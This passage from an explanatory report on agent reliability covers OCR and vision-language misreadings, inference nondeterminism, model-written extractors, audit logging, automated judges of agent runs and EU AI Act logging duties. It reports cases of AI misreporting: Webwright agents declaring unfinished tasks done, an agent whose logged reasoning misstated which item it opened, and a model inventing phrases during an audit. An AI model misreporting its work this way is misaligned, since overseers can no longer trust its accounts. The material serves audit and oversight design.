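As expected, the vision-language models' misreadings were more often real words, but about a fifth to a third of the conventional systems' misreadings were real words too. The most obvious garbage came from the vision-language models, which were the only systems to repeat a word over and over, insert formatting code or write Latin letters in the middle of Arabic lines. Kraken's good results are partly due to its training on similar books.

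Results on the Uruguayan pages were similarly mixed. In its reasoning mode, Qwen 3.6 had a median character error rate of 1.7%, compared with 5.7% for the conventional program DocTR. But its average was 11.2%, slightly worse than DocTR's 10.2%, because it failed badly on a few pages. According to Gardella and colleagues, such failures include skipped passages and endless repetition, which a simple length check could often catch. DocTR tended to keep the original spelling mistakes, while the vision-language models corrected some and left others.

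Other comparisons give conflicting results about which kind of system is more accurate. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026), Qwen3-VL had a character accuracy of only 48%, far below conventional programs such as Tesseract and EasyOCR. Vision-language models in that study often added explanations to the transcription. *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (2026) found similar error rates for a Qwen model and TrOCR, a neural OCR model. TrOCR's mistakes stayed close to the shapes on the page but could spread along a damaged line. Qwen's output remained fluent and sometimes modernised spelling without any sign of the change.

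The distinction matters much less for numbers, because a misspelled word may look wrong but almost any eight digits look like an account number. *Improving OCR Accuracy Through Multi-Classifier Verification of Visually Similar Characters* (2026) tested Tesseract, EasyOCR and TrOCR on ten fonts and traced 41.2% of their failures to characters that look alike, such as a capital O and a zero. A payment agent could receive a plausible wrong number from either kind of system.

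*Beyond OCR Accuracy* (2026) found that, after training for the task, systems with a separate OCR step gave exactly correct answers about degraded images more often than a single vision-language model did. The single model was competitive when similar answers also received credit, but a similar answer is of little use when a bank needs all eight digits of an account number.

### Reading raw text without a parser

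An agent can also put a file's text directly into a model's input. The model then receives the exact characters, so resizing and blur can't cause errors. But it still has to find, copy and count things by generating text. This leaves no tally for an auditor to inspect, whereas a parser that counts invoices can return the list it counted.

Models read short documents well. In tests by Liang and colleagues, small models such as Qwen3-4B answered over 90% of factual multiple-choice questions correctly when given the text of a single page. In *Render Before Reading*, all three models copied a sample of telecom pages without error from both images and text.

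*When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) planted absurd phrases in a collection of documents and asked a language model to find them. When the model received many documents at once, it found 4 of 144. It also listed phrases that appeared in none of the documents, including "quantum-powered toaster" and "telepathic squirrel". These resembled the planted phrases, such as "dolphin choir", so a reader who knew roughly what to expect might have accepted them.

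A text search would expose every invented phrase, because it would find no match, but it would not reveal the 140 phrases the model missed, since nobody would know to search for them. Similarly, if Northfield's customer asked an agent to list all unpaid invoices in a large text file, checking each listed invoice against the file would not reveal any that the agent missed.

### Whether confidence flags a misreading

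If models were less confident when they misread, an agent could send only the low-confidence values to a person. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes several ways to obtain a confidence score. A developer can average the model's token probabilities, prompt the model to rate its own confidence, compare several answers to the same question, or use another model to score the answer.

Jin and colleagues tested two of these on their invoices and order forms. They measured each by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct value scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The models' stated confidence scored between 0.55 and 0.74. Agreement among five answers did no better, at 0.54 to 0.73, despite needing five times as many model calls. Repetition reveals errors that vary between runs, but many of the models' errors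 were the same every time.

These scores were almost useless for automatic approval. When Jin and colleagues required that at most 10% of approved values be wrong, the software could approve only 0.1% to 7% of the values using stated confidence. Combining it with outside evidence, such as OCR text and the usual position of each field, raised the figure to between 49% and 72%. The models had given some wrong values confidence scores of 90% or more. *Geometric Risk Control for Vision-Language Model OCR* (2026) also relies on outside evidence, because models can be overconfident in text they have invented. Its method varies the image and uses the model's responses to decide whether to release the reading.

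A model can also decline to answer, which at least shows in the log. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Urdu Nastaliq Handwriting Recognition* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 refused to transcribe 5 of 2,465 images, explaining that the handwriting was too hard to read. The researchers also found those five hard to read. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite refused none, and its character error rate was 17%.

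## Getting the same reading twice

Suppose an agent reads Northfield's account number as 60381945 on Monday, and an auditor who repeats the reading on Friday gets 80381945. The readings could differ because Northfield changed its page, because someone changed the software, or because the reader gives different answers to the same input.

A deterministic extractor gives the same output for the same input, and keeping Monday's version of it prevents a software change from altering the reading. Even with both, the reading can change if Northfield edits its page.

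### Telling the three reasons apart

The same program can correctly give different answers on different days. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* includes a script that lists the next day's shows at the National Centre for the Performing Arts in Beijing. The script found no shows when it ran on 31 October 2025 and three when it ran on 1 November. The code was the same both times, but it uses the computer's clock to work out tomorrow's date. To replay the first reading, an auditor would have to restore the page and set the clock back.

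Software changes are easy to overlook when a model does the reading, because some happen on a server the user never sees. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the number or version of the GPUs that run a model can significantly change its responses. The effect is strongest in models that reason at length before answering.

An auditor can find out why two readings differ by changing one thing at a time. If Monday's extractor returns 60381945 from Monday's page and 80381945 from Friday's, the cause is the page. If Friday's extractor returns 80381945 from Monday's page, the cause is the software. One run of each combination is enough for an extractor, but a model needs many, because a single difference could be chance.

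### Why a model varies at temperature zero

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software then picks one. The *temperature* setting controls how much chance affects the choice. At zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the output should be the same every time, but in practice it often isn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of this variation to how servers group requests.

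Part of the explanation is that computers store the numbers in a model with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 plus 8 is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

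The order in which a GPU adds numbers changes with the size of the *batch*, the group of requests that a server processes together. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers. When the row is alone, the GPU splits it between two processors and computes (a + b) + (c + d). When there are four rows, each processor takes whole rows and adds the numbers in each from left to right. The two totals can differ in their last digits. A common theory attributes such differences to the GPU's many cores, which may finish their work in a different order each time, but when Thinking Machines ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical.

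Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. If the server received the same set of requests again, it would return the same answers, but each customer controls only their own request.

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

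Once one token differs, later ones usually do too, because each token depends on the text before it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in changing batches. The two outputs for each request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but most diverged completely soon after the first mismatch.

Many of these differences are only in the wording. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, gave two models 1,319 school-level maths problems at three levels of server load. The text of Qwen3-30B-A3B's solution changed on 790 problems, but its final answer changed on only 33, or 2.5%. Llama-3.1-70B's text changed on 484 problems and its final answer on 16.

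Rounding differences are tiny, so they change a token only when two candidates are almost equally probable. That is unlikely for a clearly printed 6, but a smudged digit might be read as a 6 in one run and an 8 in another. If repeated readings disagree, the auditor has good reason to look at the image. Agreement is weaker evidence that a reading is correct, because many of the errors that Jin and colleagues found on invoices were the same in every run.

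### What a repeatable model costs

The direct remedy is to make the GPU add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. But the fixed order is often not the fastest. In a test with a smaller model, Thinking Machines generated 1,000 short texts in 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the fixed order. Improving one component cut the 55 seconds to 42.

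vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models on servers, now offer a fixed order as an option. Gond and colleagues found that one person using such an option can slow down everyone else. Their server generated 931 tokens per second for 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower method, and the rate fell to 415 tokens per second.

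Later systems reduce the slowdown in different ways. Gond and colleagues' LLM-42 generates text at full speed, recomputes it in fixed-size blocks and redoes any part that does not match. CoRun processes each prompt alone and then pads every batch to the same size. Detent keeps the fast methods and holds constant only the few settings that let the batch change the order of additions.

| System | Date | Measured cost |
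|---|---|---|
| LLM-42 | January 2026 | 1.16 to 1.20 times Detent's response time when 2% of requests must be deterministic, and 3.9 to 5.1 times when all must be |
| CoRun | August 2026 | 32.6 milliseconds for one generation step, against 19.4 with standard software and 88.4 with a fixed order |
| Detent | November 2026 | 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard time per token, against 1.67 to 10.3 times for the options in vLLM and SGLang |

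The table is only a rough ranking, because CoRun's and Detent's developers each tested their own system, on different models. The LLM-42 figures come from Xin and colleagues, who adapted that competing system to their own server.

These guarantees hold only while the model, hardware, software and settings stay the same. Xin and colleagues point out that anyone with an identical set-up could rerun a request and check that every bit of the output matches. A company that uses a model through an API can do this only if the provider offers a deterministic mode and keeps the old set-up running.

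A model can give the same reading every time and still be wrong. In the maths test, Qwen3-30B-A3B solved between 93.7% and 94.0% of the problems on the standard server and 93.6% with SGLang's deterministic option, so repeatability did not improve accuracy. If a model on a deterministic server reads a smudged 6 as an 8, it will do so every time, as one of the Xerox machines repeated its errors.

### Fifty readings in a row

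Small variations matter more over a long run. Suppose an agent makes 50 readings, and each has a probability of 0.99 of coming out the same in a replay. Assume also that the readings are independent, which means that a change in one makes a change in another neither more nor less likely. The probability that all 50 repeat is then

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605,

or about 60%. For a 95% chance of repeating the whole run, each reading would need a probability of about 0.999.

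If each of the 50 readings has a 0.99 probability of repeating but the readings aren't independent, the probability that the whole run repeats could be anywhere from 50% to 99%. If a busy server changed all 50 readings in 1% of replays and none in the rest, the whole run would repeat 99% of the time. If no two readings ever changed in the same replay, it would repeat only half the time.

One reading can also determine what the agent reads next. If the agent misreads an invoice number during a replay, it may open the wrong invoice, and its later readings will have no counterparts in the original run. An auditor can avoid this by replaying each reading on its own, using the input saved for it.

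### Whether an agent decides the same way twice

*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tested whether entire agent runs repeat. This IBM study first appeared in January 2026, and a March revision replaced simulated results with 4,705 measured runs. Seven models worked at temperature zero on three financial tasks with 50 cases each. In one task, the agent had to escalate, investigate or dismiss alerts about suspicious transactions. The agents got structured data, such as a customer's risk rating, from simulated tools. Fixed code therefore extracted the data, while a model chose the tool calls and interpreted the results.

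Khatchadourian measures three things separately. The first is the *trajectory*, the sequence of tool calls with their arguments and results. "Action determinism" is the share of runs that use the same tools in the same order as a reference run, and "signature determinism" also requires the same arguments. The second is the decision. For N runs on a case q, decision determinism is

DecDet(q) = (1/N) Σ 1[dᵢ = d₁],

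where dᵢ is the decision in run i, and the bracket counts 1 if it matches the decision in the reference run, d₁, and 0 if it does not. The third is faithfulness to evidence, which is the share of claims in the agent's explanation that match something it retrieved. A fixed rule checks for shared words, names and numbers, because a language model acting as judge would add variation of its own. On a sample of 100, the rule agreed with human reviewers 89% of the time.

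The results for the alerts use a stricter standard, under which a case counts as repeatable only if every run agrees.

| Model | Same decision in every run | Same tool calls in every run | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 38% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 86% | 92% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82% | 44% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72% | 44% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% | 41% | 40% |
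| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68% | 66% | 52% |

An agent can make the same tool calls and still reach different decisions. For at least 6% of the alerts, gpt-oss made identical calls in every run but did not always reach the same decision, so the variation came from its interpretation of the data. For at least 28% of the alerts, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the same decision in every run even though its tool calls differed.

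Repeatability also doesn't imply accuracy. Qwen2.5 chose "investigate" for 76% of the alerts, although that was the right answer for only 10 of the 50. A program that always answered "dismiss" would be perfectly repeatable and right half the time, which is better than four of the six models in the table. Across 21 combinations of model and task, the correlation between decision determinism and accuracy was −0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.49 to 0.31. Khatchadourian concludes that there is no evidence of a relationship, but that the sample is too small to rule one out. Detecting a moderate relationship reliably would take at least 611 combinations.

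The relationship between repeatability and faithfulness is still unknown. The first version of the study reported a positive correlation of 0.45, but this was an artefact of the simulated data. The revised study did not measure faithfulness in the agent runs, because having people check so many explanations would have cost too much.

Some of the variation probably came from the providers' servers. Anthropic's API did not let users set a seed, a number that fixes a program's random choices, and Google's accepted one without guaranteeing the same output. The test was also harder for models running on local machines, whose outputs had to match across eight runs, compared with usually only three for models behind APIs. Newer models have since replaced most of those in the table.

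Khatchadourian argues that the decision matters most in an audit, even if the route to it varies, and recommends pass^k for compliance work. This is the probability that all of k trials succeed, the same kind of calculation as the one for 50 readings. But a repeated decision may not satisfy an auditor investigating a payment. If an agent takes Northfield's account number from the current invoice in one run and from an old email in the next, it may pay the same account both times, but only one of those payments is based on the right evidence.

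### Using the model to write the extractor

Designers can also have a model work out how to read a site and write a script that does all later readings. For Northfield, the script might open an invoice, find the number after "Pay to account" and stop if the number does not have eight digits. The model may write a different script on another day, but a given script always returns the same number from the same saved page. An auditor can also read and test the script.

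*Language Models Enable Simple Systems for Generating Structured Views* (Arora, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early form of this approach, a system called Evaporate that turns large document collections into tables. In one version, the model read every document. In another, it read a small sample and wrote short programs to extract each field. The programs were much cheaper to run, but their F1 score was 13.8 points lower on average. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a system returns wrong values or misses right ones.

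The functions varied widely in quality, and over 40% scored below 25. Arora and colleagues therefore had the model write many functions for each field and compared their output with the model's own readings of up to ten documents. Evaporate discarded the weak functions and combined the rest by a weighted vote. This version scored about 10 points higher than having the model read every document, and on collections of 10,000 documents the model processed 110 times fewer of them. However, the model's readings serve as the answer key, so a misreading in the sample can favour a bad function.

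An empty result can also be ambiguous. Arora and colleagues describe a function that looks for product codes beginning with a lower-case "k". It returns nothing when the code begins with a capital "K", just as it would if the document had no code.

*Co-Scraper* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system that writes a script from three sample pages and reuses it across a whole website. On most of the test sites it extracted about 90% of fields correctly, but it got every field right on only 71% of pages. That is roughly what independent errors would produce, since a 90% success rate on each of three to five fields would leave between 59% and 73% of pages fully correct. On university websites, a subject absent from the training data, 67% of pages were fully correct.

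*Webwright*, a 2026 Microsoft Research project by Lu, Xu and colleagues, extends the approach to whole tasks on live websites. The model works in a terminal, where it writes Playwright code, starts a browser, inspects the results and revises the code. It often reported tasks as finished when they were not. The agent therefore has to run its final script in a fresh folder and check the logs and screenshots before it can stop, although the model also does this check.

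Lu and colleagues tested Webwright on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 websites, and used a language model to score the results. GPT-5.4 completed 86.7% of the tasks at an average of $2.37 each. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 84.7% at an average of $6.09 each. It took fewer steps but cost more because of its higher prices. On Odysseys, a benchmark of 200 longer tasks that span several websites, GPT-5.4 scored 60.1% with Webwright and 33.5% without it.

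These scores measure how often the agent completed a task, not how long its scripts kept working. The cost is also for writing the script. If a company used a $2.37 script for 250 daily readings, writing it would cost less than one cent per reading, before any repairs. Webwright can package a script as a command that takes arguments, such as an invoice number, and a smaller model can choose which command to run. The model's choice may vary between runs, but the code that does the reading is fixed.

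How the model writes the code also matters, because a Python script that ignores every exception can fail without showing an error. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* prohibits such scripts, and its agent compares each script's answer with a screenshot of the page. The agent produced a script in 71% of attempts, and 96.3% of those scripts passed a human check.

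### When the page changes

A script can stop working even when the information it reads has not changed. *LiveWeb-IE* (2026) compares a page from the DPLA website in January 2018 with the same page in November 2025. The title, image and link were identical, but the layout and DOM had changed. Wang and colleagues mention that much smaller edits can also break a script, such as inserting an element or renaming a class, the label that styling rules use to identify an element.

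If the script fails with an error, code that follows fixed rules can sometimes repair it. *Beyond LLM-based test automation* (2026) describes a system for testing websites that keeps an ordered list of ways to find each element. For an "Add to Bag" button, the list includes test identifiers, accessibility labels, style classes and the visible text. When a saved selector fails, the system deletes it and searches for that one element again, which takes about 3 to 5 seconds. Having a language model examine the whole page again takes 30 to 90 seconds. If the search finds nothing, the system marks the step as failed and saves a screenshot.

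When a model rewrites the selectors, as in *Social-Annotate*, code can test the new ones on a saved page before trying them in a live browser. For payments, it would be safer to test a repaired script on several old invoices with known account numbers, since a wrong selector might happen to work on one page.

Repairing the script makes it harder to explain why two readings differ. If Northfield redesigns its site on Wednesday and a model rewrites the script that evening, both the page and the script will have changed by Friday.

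The greater danger is still a script that keeps running after a redesign and returns the wrong value. Lu and colleagues list this as a cost of maintaining a script library. They recommend checking scripts before reuse and retiring those that no longer work. They also expect agents to return to individual clicks and keystrokes when a site is new, unstable or inaccessible to code. If the agent then reads Northfield's account number from a screenshot, a second reading may differ, so the log should record the switch.

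## What an audit record can show afterwards

Suppose the company discovers in the spring that its £4,310.00 went to account 80381945, although Northfield's invoice gave 60381945. The bank's record shows only the number the agent typed. To find out where the first digit changed, an investigator has to reconstruct one step of the agent's run from whatever its software saved at the time.

### What to save for one step

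An investigator would need the raw capture, the extractor's version, the extracted value with its provenance, the model's input and output, the action, and the result. For this payment, the record might look like this:

```
step       14, 1 December 2026, 09:12:07
capture    page-14.html and screen-14.png, with a hash of each
extractor  snapshot 2.3, all elements, full depth
value      account = 60381945, from element e6 of the invoice page
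model      name, exact version, temperature 0
  input    prompt-14.txt, with a hash
  output   type "80381945" into the account field
action     typed "80381945" at 09:12:09
result     account field contains "80381945"
```

A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. In this record, the extractor returned the right number and the model typed a different one, so the model made the error. If the value line had read 80381945, the investigator could rerun version 2.3 of the extractor on the saved page and compare the result with the page's text. If the page had given the wrong number, both the extractor and the model would have worked correctly.

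The saved prompt matters because a model often works from more than the current page. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) identifies eight points where the code around a model moves information. At some of these points, the code summarizes older steps or copies a fact into long-term memory, and either can lose a detail or its source. The model in step 14 might have taken 80381945 from an old summary.

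In this design, ordinary code writes a record at each of the eight points, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. Each record lists the sources of the input text and identifies the output text, so an investigator can trace a value backward. It also contains the hash of the previous record, so a later edit or deletion breaks the chain. The agent cannot write to the record storage.

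Shah and Kathrotia tested how well audit records reveal faults, using 240 simulated runs, half of them with planted faults. A log of tool calls alone revealed 16.7% of the faults. The full records revealed 98.3%, with no false alarms, and identified the exact step at fault equally often. Without the links between sources and outputs, they identified the step only 48.3% of the time. Shah and Kathrotia designed both the records and the test, and the planted faults were of the kinds the records were built to reveal, so real failures would probably be harder to trace. They have not yet tested the design end to end on live web and desktop agents.

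### What one agent actually saves

*StructAgent*, published in July 2026, lists the files its software writes for each run:

| File or folder | Contents |
|---|---|
| `args.json` | Model aliases, task set, screen size, step limit, memory settings, and which checks were on |
| `result.txt` and retry summaries | Final success or failure |
| `boundary_verify/` | Decisions on whether each part of the task was complete, with the evidence |
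| `done_auditor/` | The final check before the agent could stop |
| `planner_memory_debug/` | Stored advice that the planning model received |
| `stuck_diagnosis/` | Explanations of failures and suggested remedies |

Its record of each step includes the screenshot, the page address, the text of the accessibility tree, the model's response and the code that carried out the action.

The log distinguishes between fixed checks and model judgements. When a model reviews part of a task, it can request one of seven kinds of fixed check, such as searching a file for a phrase or reading a spreadsheet cell. If the check gives a clear answer, that answer overrides the model's own view of the screen, and the log records which check was used. If not, the model's view decides the result, and the log records that instead.

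Unlike the record for step 14, the list omits the extractor version and identifies models by alias, a name that a provider may later point to a different version. Even with an exact model version, a rerun might not give the same answer, and the developers acknowledge that reruns are not bit-exact.

Replaying the recorded commands can also fail. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), replay reconstructed 70 of 94 recorded runs. The other 24 had printed values that change between executions.

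### A structured log and a folder of screenshots

If one company kept only a structured log with the saved pages, and another kept only the screenshots and the final payment, their investigators could answer different questions.

| Question | Structured log with saved pages | Folder of screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Which other payments went to 80381945? | A text search finds them | Someone has to read the images, or run OCR on them |
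| Which element supplied the number? | Element e6, at a stated time | The image shows the number but not whether the agent took it from there |
| Would the extractor return the same value again? | Rerun it on the saved page | There is nothing to rerun |
| Did a dialog cover the number? | Often unclear | Visible |
| Was there a notice about new bank details? | Yes, if the saved page contains it | Yes, if it was on the screen |
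| Why did the model type an 8? | Unknown | Unknown |

Structured records are better at exposing mistakes that are small or invisible on the screen. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that types two entries into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent cells. This looks almost right in a screenshot, but a program that reads the cells finds the error at once. In one of *StructAgent*'s tasks, the agent seemed to have exported an image from a document, but a check of the disk found no such file.

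Screenshots can reveal that the structured record is wrong. *StructAgent* reviews 100 cases in which a verifier with structured evidence disagreed with one that used only screenshots. The structured verifier was right in 63, the screenshot verifier in 31, and 6 were unclear. In some of the 31, the structured verifier had used out-of-date information or tested something that only resembled the goal.

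A screenshot can also expose a misreading. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping agent that wrote the brand name "Cardon" as "Caron" in its notes. A model noticed the missing letter when it compared the notes with the screenshots. An investigator with only the notes would have had no reason to doubt them.

Neither kind of record explains why the model typed an 8. Many agents write out their reasoning, but that text is model output too, and it can be false. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to open the product in the second row and second column of a shop page. It opened one from the first row but wrote in its logged reasoning that this was the item in the second row.

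### Why screenshots need more care

An agent's software can drop the output of a command from the model's input and retrieve the original later. Shah and Kathrotia point out that this does not work for a screenshot of an interface that has since changed. Many agents shorten their input by replacing old screenshots with text summaries or compressed copies. If the software does not also save the originals, an investigator who has only a summary can't check whether an account number in it matched the screen.

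Pixels also carry no label showing where they came from. Suppose Northfield's page includes a chat window run by another company, and a message in it gives a new account number. The DOM would normally place the window in a frame with its own web address, but the screenshot shows the text without that address. Software that detects buttons and text in images can help establish what the agent clicked, but not who supplied it. According to Shah and Kathrotia, assigning a source requires matching the position to the DOM or to the operating system's window data. Otherwise the designer has to treat everything on the screen as untrusted.

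Matching a screenshot to the page structure works only if the software captured both at nearly the same moment. If it captured the page structure two seconds before the screenshot, a message that appeared in between will be in the screenshot but not in the page structure.

### Automated judges of agent runs

Few companies can pay people to review every run, so many use a language model as a judge. Lù and colleagues measured how well this works on 1,302 web-agent runs that experts had labelled as successes or failures. A judge received the goal, the agent's actions and stated reasoning, and either the accessibility tree or a screenshot of the final page. The researchers also scored the fixed rules that the original benchmarks use.

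They report two figures for each judge. *Precision* is the share of runs the judge accepted that experts also accepted. *Recall* is the share of runs the experts accepted that the judge also accepted. The table adds results from *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a November study of newer judges on the same benchmark.

| Judge | Evidence of the final page | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Varies by task, such as the page's address or the answer's wording | 83.8% | 55.9% |
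| GPT-4o | Accessibility tree | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o | Screenshot | 68.1% | 80.3% |
| Newer language models | Accessibility tree | 77–89% | 35–65% |
| Kev-4B, a small model that outputs a probability | Accessibility tree | 65.3% | 88.0% |

The fixed rules rejected 44% of the successful runs. One task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent answered Acadia National Park in a full sentence, and the rule rejected the answer because it accepted only the park's name. Such errors can distort comparisons between models as well as totals. On one set of tasks, the rules ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, while the experts ranked GPT-4o higher.

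The judge performed about the same with a tree as with a screenshot. In a further test with GPT-4o mini, precision was 61.5% with the tree, 64.5% with the screenshot, and 60.7% with neither, when the judge had only the agent's actions and the agent's own account of them. Because the observations added so little, these judges seem to have relied mainly on the agent's account, which an audit is supposed to test.

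The newer language models are stricter than GPT-4o but miss more successes. Kev-4B misses fewer successes but wrongly accepts more failures. All of them have trouble detecting side effects, such as an unrequested purchase. The language models in *To Jev or Not to Jev* had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of only 27% to 34% for side effects, compared with 84% to 90% for detecting agents that repeated the same actions.

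Better handling of screenshots can help a judge catch failed runs. Rosset and colleagues built a judge that compares every screenshot with each requirement of the task and then examines the most relevant screenshots. On two sets of runs, it accepted 1% and 8% of the runs that people had marked as failures, while WebVoyager's older judge accepted 45% and 60%. However, the new judge also rejected about a third of the successes. When the older judge used the same underlying model, GPT-5.2, its false acceptance rates fell to 10% and 28%, so the model accounts for part of the gain and the design for the rest.

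The human labels are uncertain too. Rosset and colleagues rechecked 30 runs that the AgentRewardBench experts had marked as successful and disagreed with 8 of the labels. Some of the disagreement came from different ideas of success, such as whether a user would mind a booking made through another website. A judge's measured precision still depends on whose labels are used.

### Fixed checks and long recordings

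In *OpenComputer*, fixed code that inspects the final state of desktop programs matched people's judgments on 113 of 120 runs, while a model that reviewed the screenshots matched them on 95. But the benchmark includes only tasks that code can check. Wei and colleagues excluded 17 others, including some that depended on whether an arrow in a diagram visibly joined the right boxes.

The coded checks also needed repair before they worked this well. They disagreed with a model reviewer on 159 of 450 practice tasks, and they were wrong on 76 of those. After the repairs, the checks' agreement with people rose from 85.2% to 94.1%. The model reviewer was therefore useful for finding bugs in the checks, even though it was less accurate overall.

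Fixed rules find only the kinds of faults they were written to detect. The rule engine in *trajectory-judge* (2026) caught every fault of four types and none of two others. A stricter rule about the order of tool calls then caught all 50 faults of one of the missed types, but it also flagged 27 of 47 runs that had passed the test's own check.

Long recordings are difficult for any judge. In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) had people record themselves doing computer tasks, and half of the recordings ran to more than 120 steps. They then paired some recordings with a slightly different instruction, so that the work looked competent but did not satisfy the request. In one case, the instruction called for a triangle in a logo, but the recording showed a pentagon. On the harder tasks, the best judge, GPT-5.5 with tools for opening individual screenshots, accepted 71.8% of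 the valid recordings and rejected 90.0% of the mismatched ones, a precision of about 84%. When the same model received the whole recording at once, it accepted fewer of the valid recordings and rejected fewer of the mismatched ones.

An investigator usually also wants to know which step went wrong, and judges rarely agree on that. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, three judges from different model families named the same step in only 3 of 57 runs. Two GPT-6 judges agreed on 52, but they also found a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs, so agreement between closely related models is weak evidence that they have found the right step.

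Judges that look for broken rules can produce more false alarms than findings. *PROBE* (2026) describes one that flagged 159 of 207 cases as policy violations, while people flagged 42. The judge caught 90% of the real violations, but only 24% of its flags were correct. Such a judge could still be useful for choosing which cases a person should review, but not for deciding them.

A judge's accuracy can also change when the agent does. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) found that judges accepted a larger share of failed coding work from more capable agents, probably because their failures look more convincing. A company that tested its judge on last year's agent would have to test it again after upgrading the agent.

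### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, a category that includes AI used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the organisation that uses it monitor its operation. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and users respectively to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

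For most systems, the Act does not explicitly require a record of observations. Article 12 does not mention screenshots, page structure or model inputs. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Logs for these systems must include the input data that led to a match, the database used, the time of use and the people who verified the result.

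The general wording of these articles may require more than a log of actions, although it doesn't spell this out and a provider could argue that such a log is enough. If the main risk is that an agent misreads a document, a log that leaves out how the agent read it would do little to identify that risk. A company that uses an agent only to pay suppliers probably has no duty under these articles, because paying invoices is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. An agent that screens job applications would normally be covered.

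These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the uses on the Act's list, such as hiring, and the later one to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

### Storage and privacy

Structured records are small and quick to write. In the test by Shah and Kathrotia, a record averaged 524 bytes, and writing one typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond. A thousand records would fill about half a megabyte, not counting the saved pages and prompts they point to, while a thousand full screenshots would fill hundreds of megabytes or more.

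Large recordings are also awkward to review. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) reports that judging one run could require sending hundreds of screenshots, about 500 megabytes, in a single request. A company can save space by storing only the parts of the screen that changed, or a cropped region around each click. But cropping might remove the dialog or notice that explains an error.

Every record of what an agent read is also a copy of someone's data. Shah and Kathrotia suggest replacing identifiers in the log with keyed hashes, which only someone with a secret key can compute. An investigator with the key could then find every payment to a given account without the log showing any account numbers. An ordinary hash would offer little protection, because there are only 100 million possible eight-digit account numbers and a computer could try them all quickly.

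Keyed hashes don't work for images, because a person has to be able to see the picture. A screenshot of Northfield's invoice might also show an employee's email or another supplier's prices. Software can black out personal details before storage, but an account number is the kind of detail it would remove. Saved pages have a similar problem, because the DOM can contain text that never appeared on the screen. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the full text in an encrypted or access-controlled store, with only hashes and pointers in the log itself.

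Deleting old records limits the privacy risk but can remove evidence an audit needs. If an agent saves Northfield's account number to its memory and uses it a year later, an investigator would need the original reading to check the number. Shah and Kathrotia would therefore keep the source for as long as the memory exists, which may be much longer than six months.

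## When the page structure and the screen disagree

Some agents receive a screenshot and a structured description at the same step. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, found that 27% of the 40 open-source agent programs they examined combine the two, while 58% use only screenshots and 15% use only structure. Each source can fill gaps in the other, but when they conflict, the model has to choose between them.

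Suppose Northfield corrects a wrong account number on its invoice page while the agent is working. If the software saves the page structure just before the correction and the screenshot just after, the model receives 80381945 as text and 60381945 as an image. Each capture accurately shows the page at the moment it was taken.

### How the two come apart without an attacker

Web pages keep changing while a model decides what to do. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) lists scripts, timers, rendering and network responses among the causes. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) measured an average of 6.51 seconds between the screenshot and the action based on it when Claude Opus 4.6 performed ten desktop tasks. If the software refreshes only the page structure or only the screenshot in that time, the model receives an old version of the page beside a new one.

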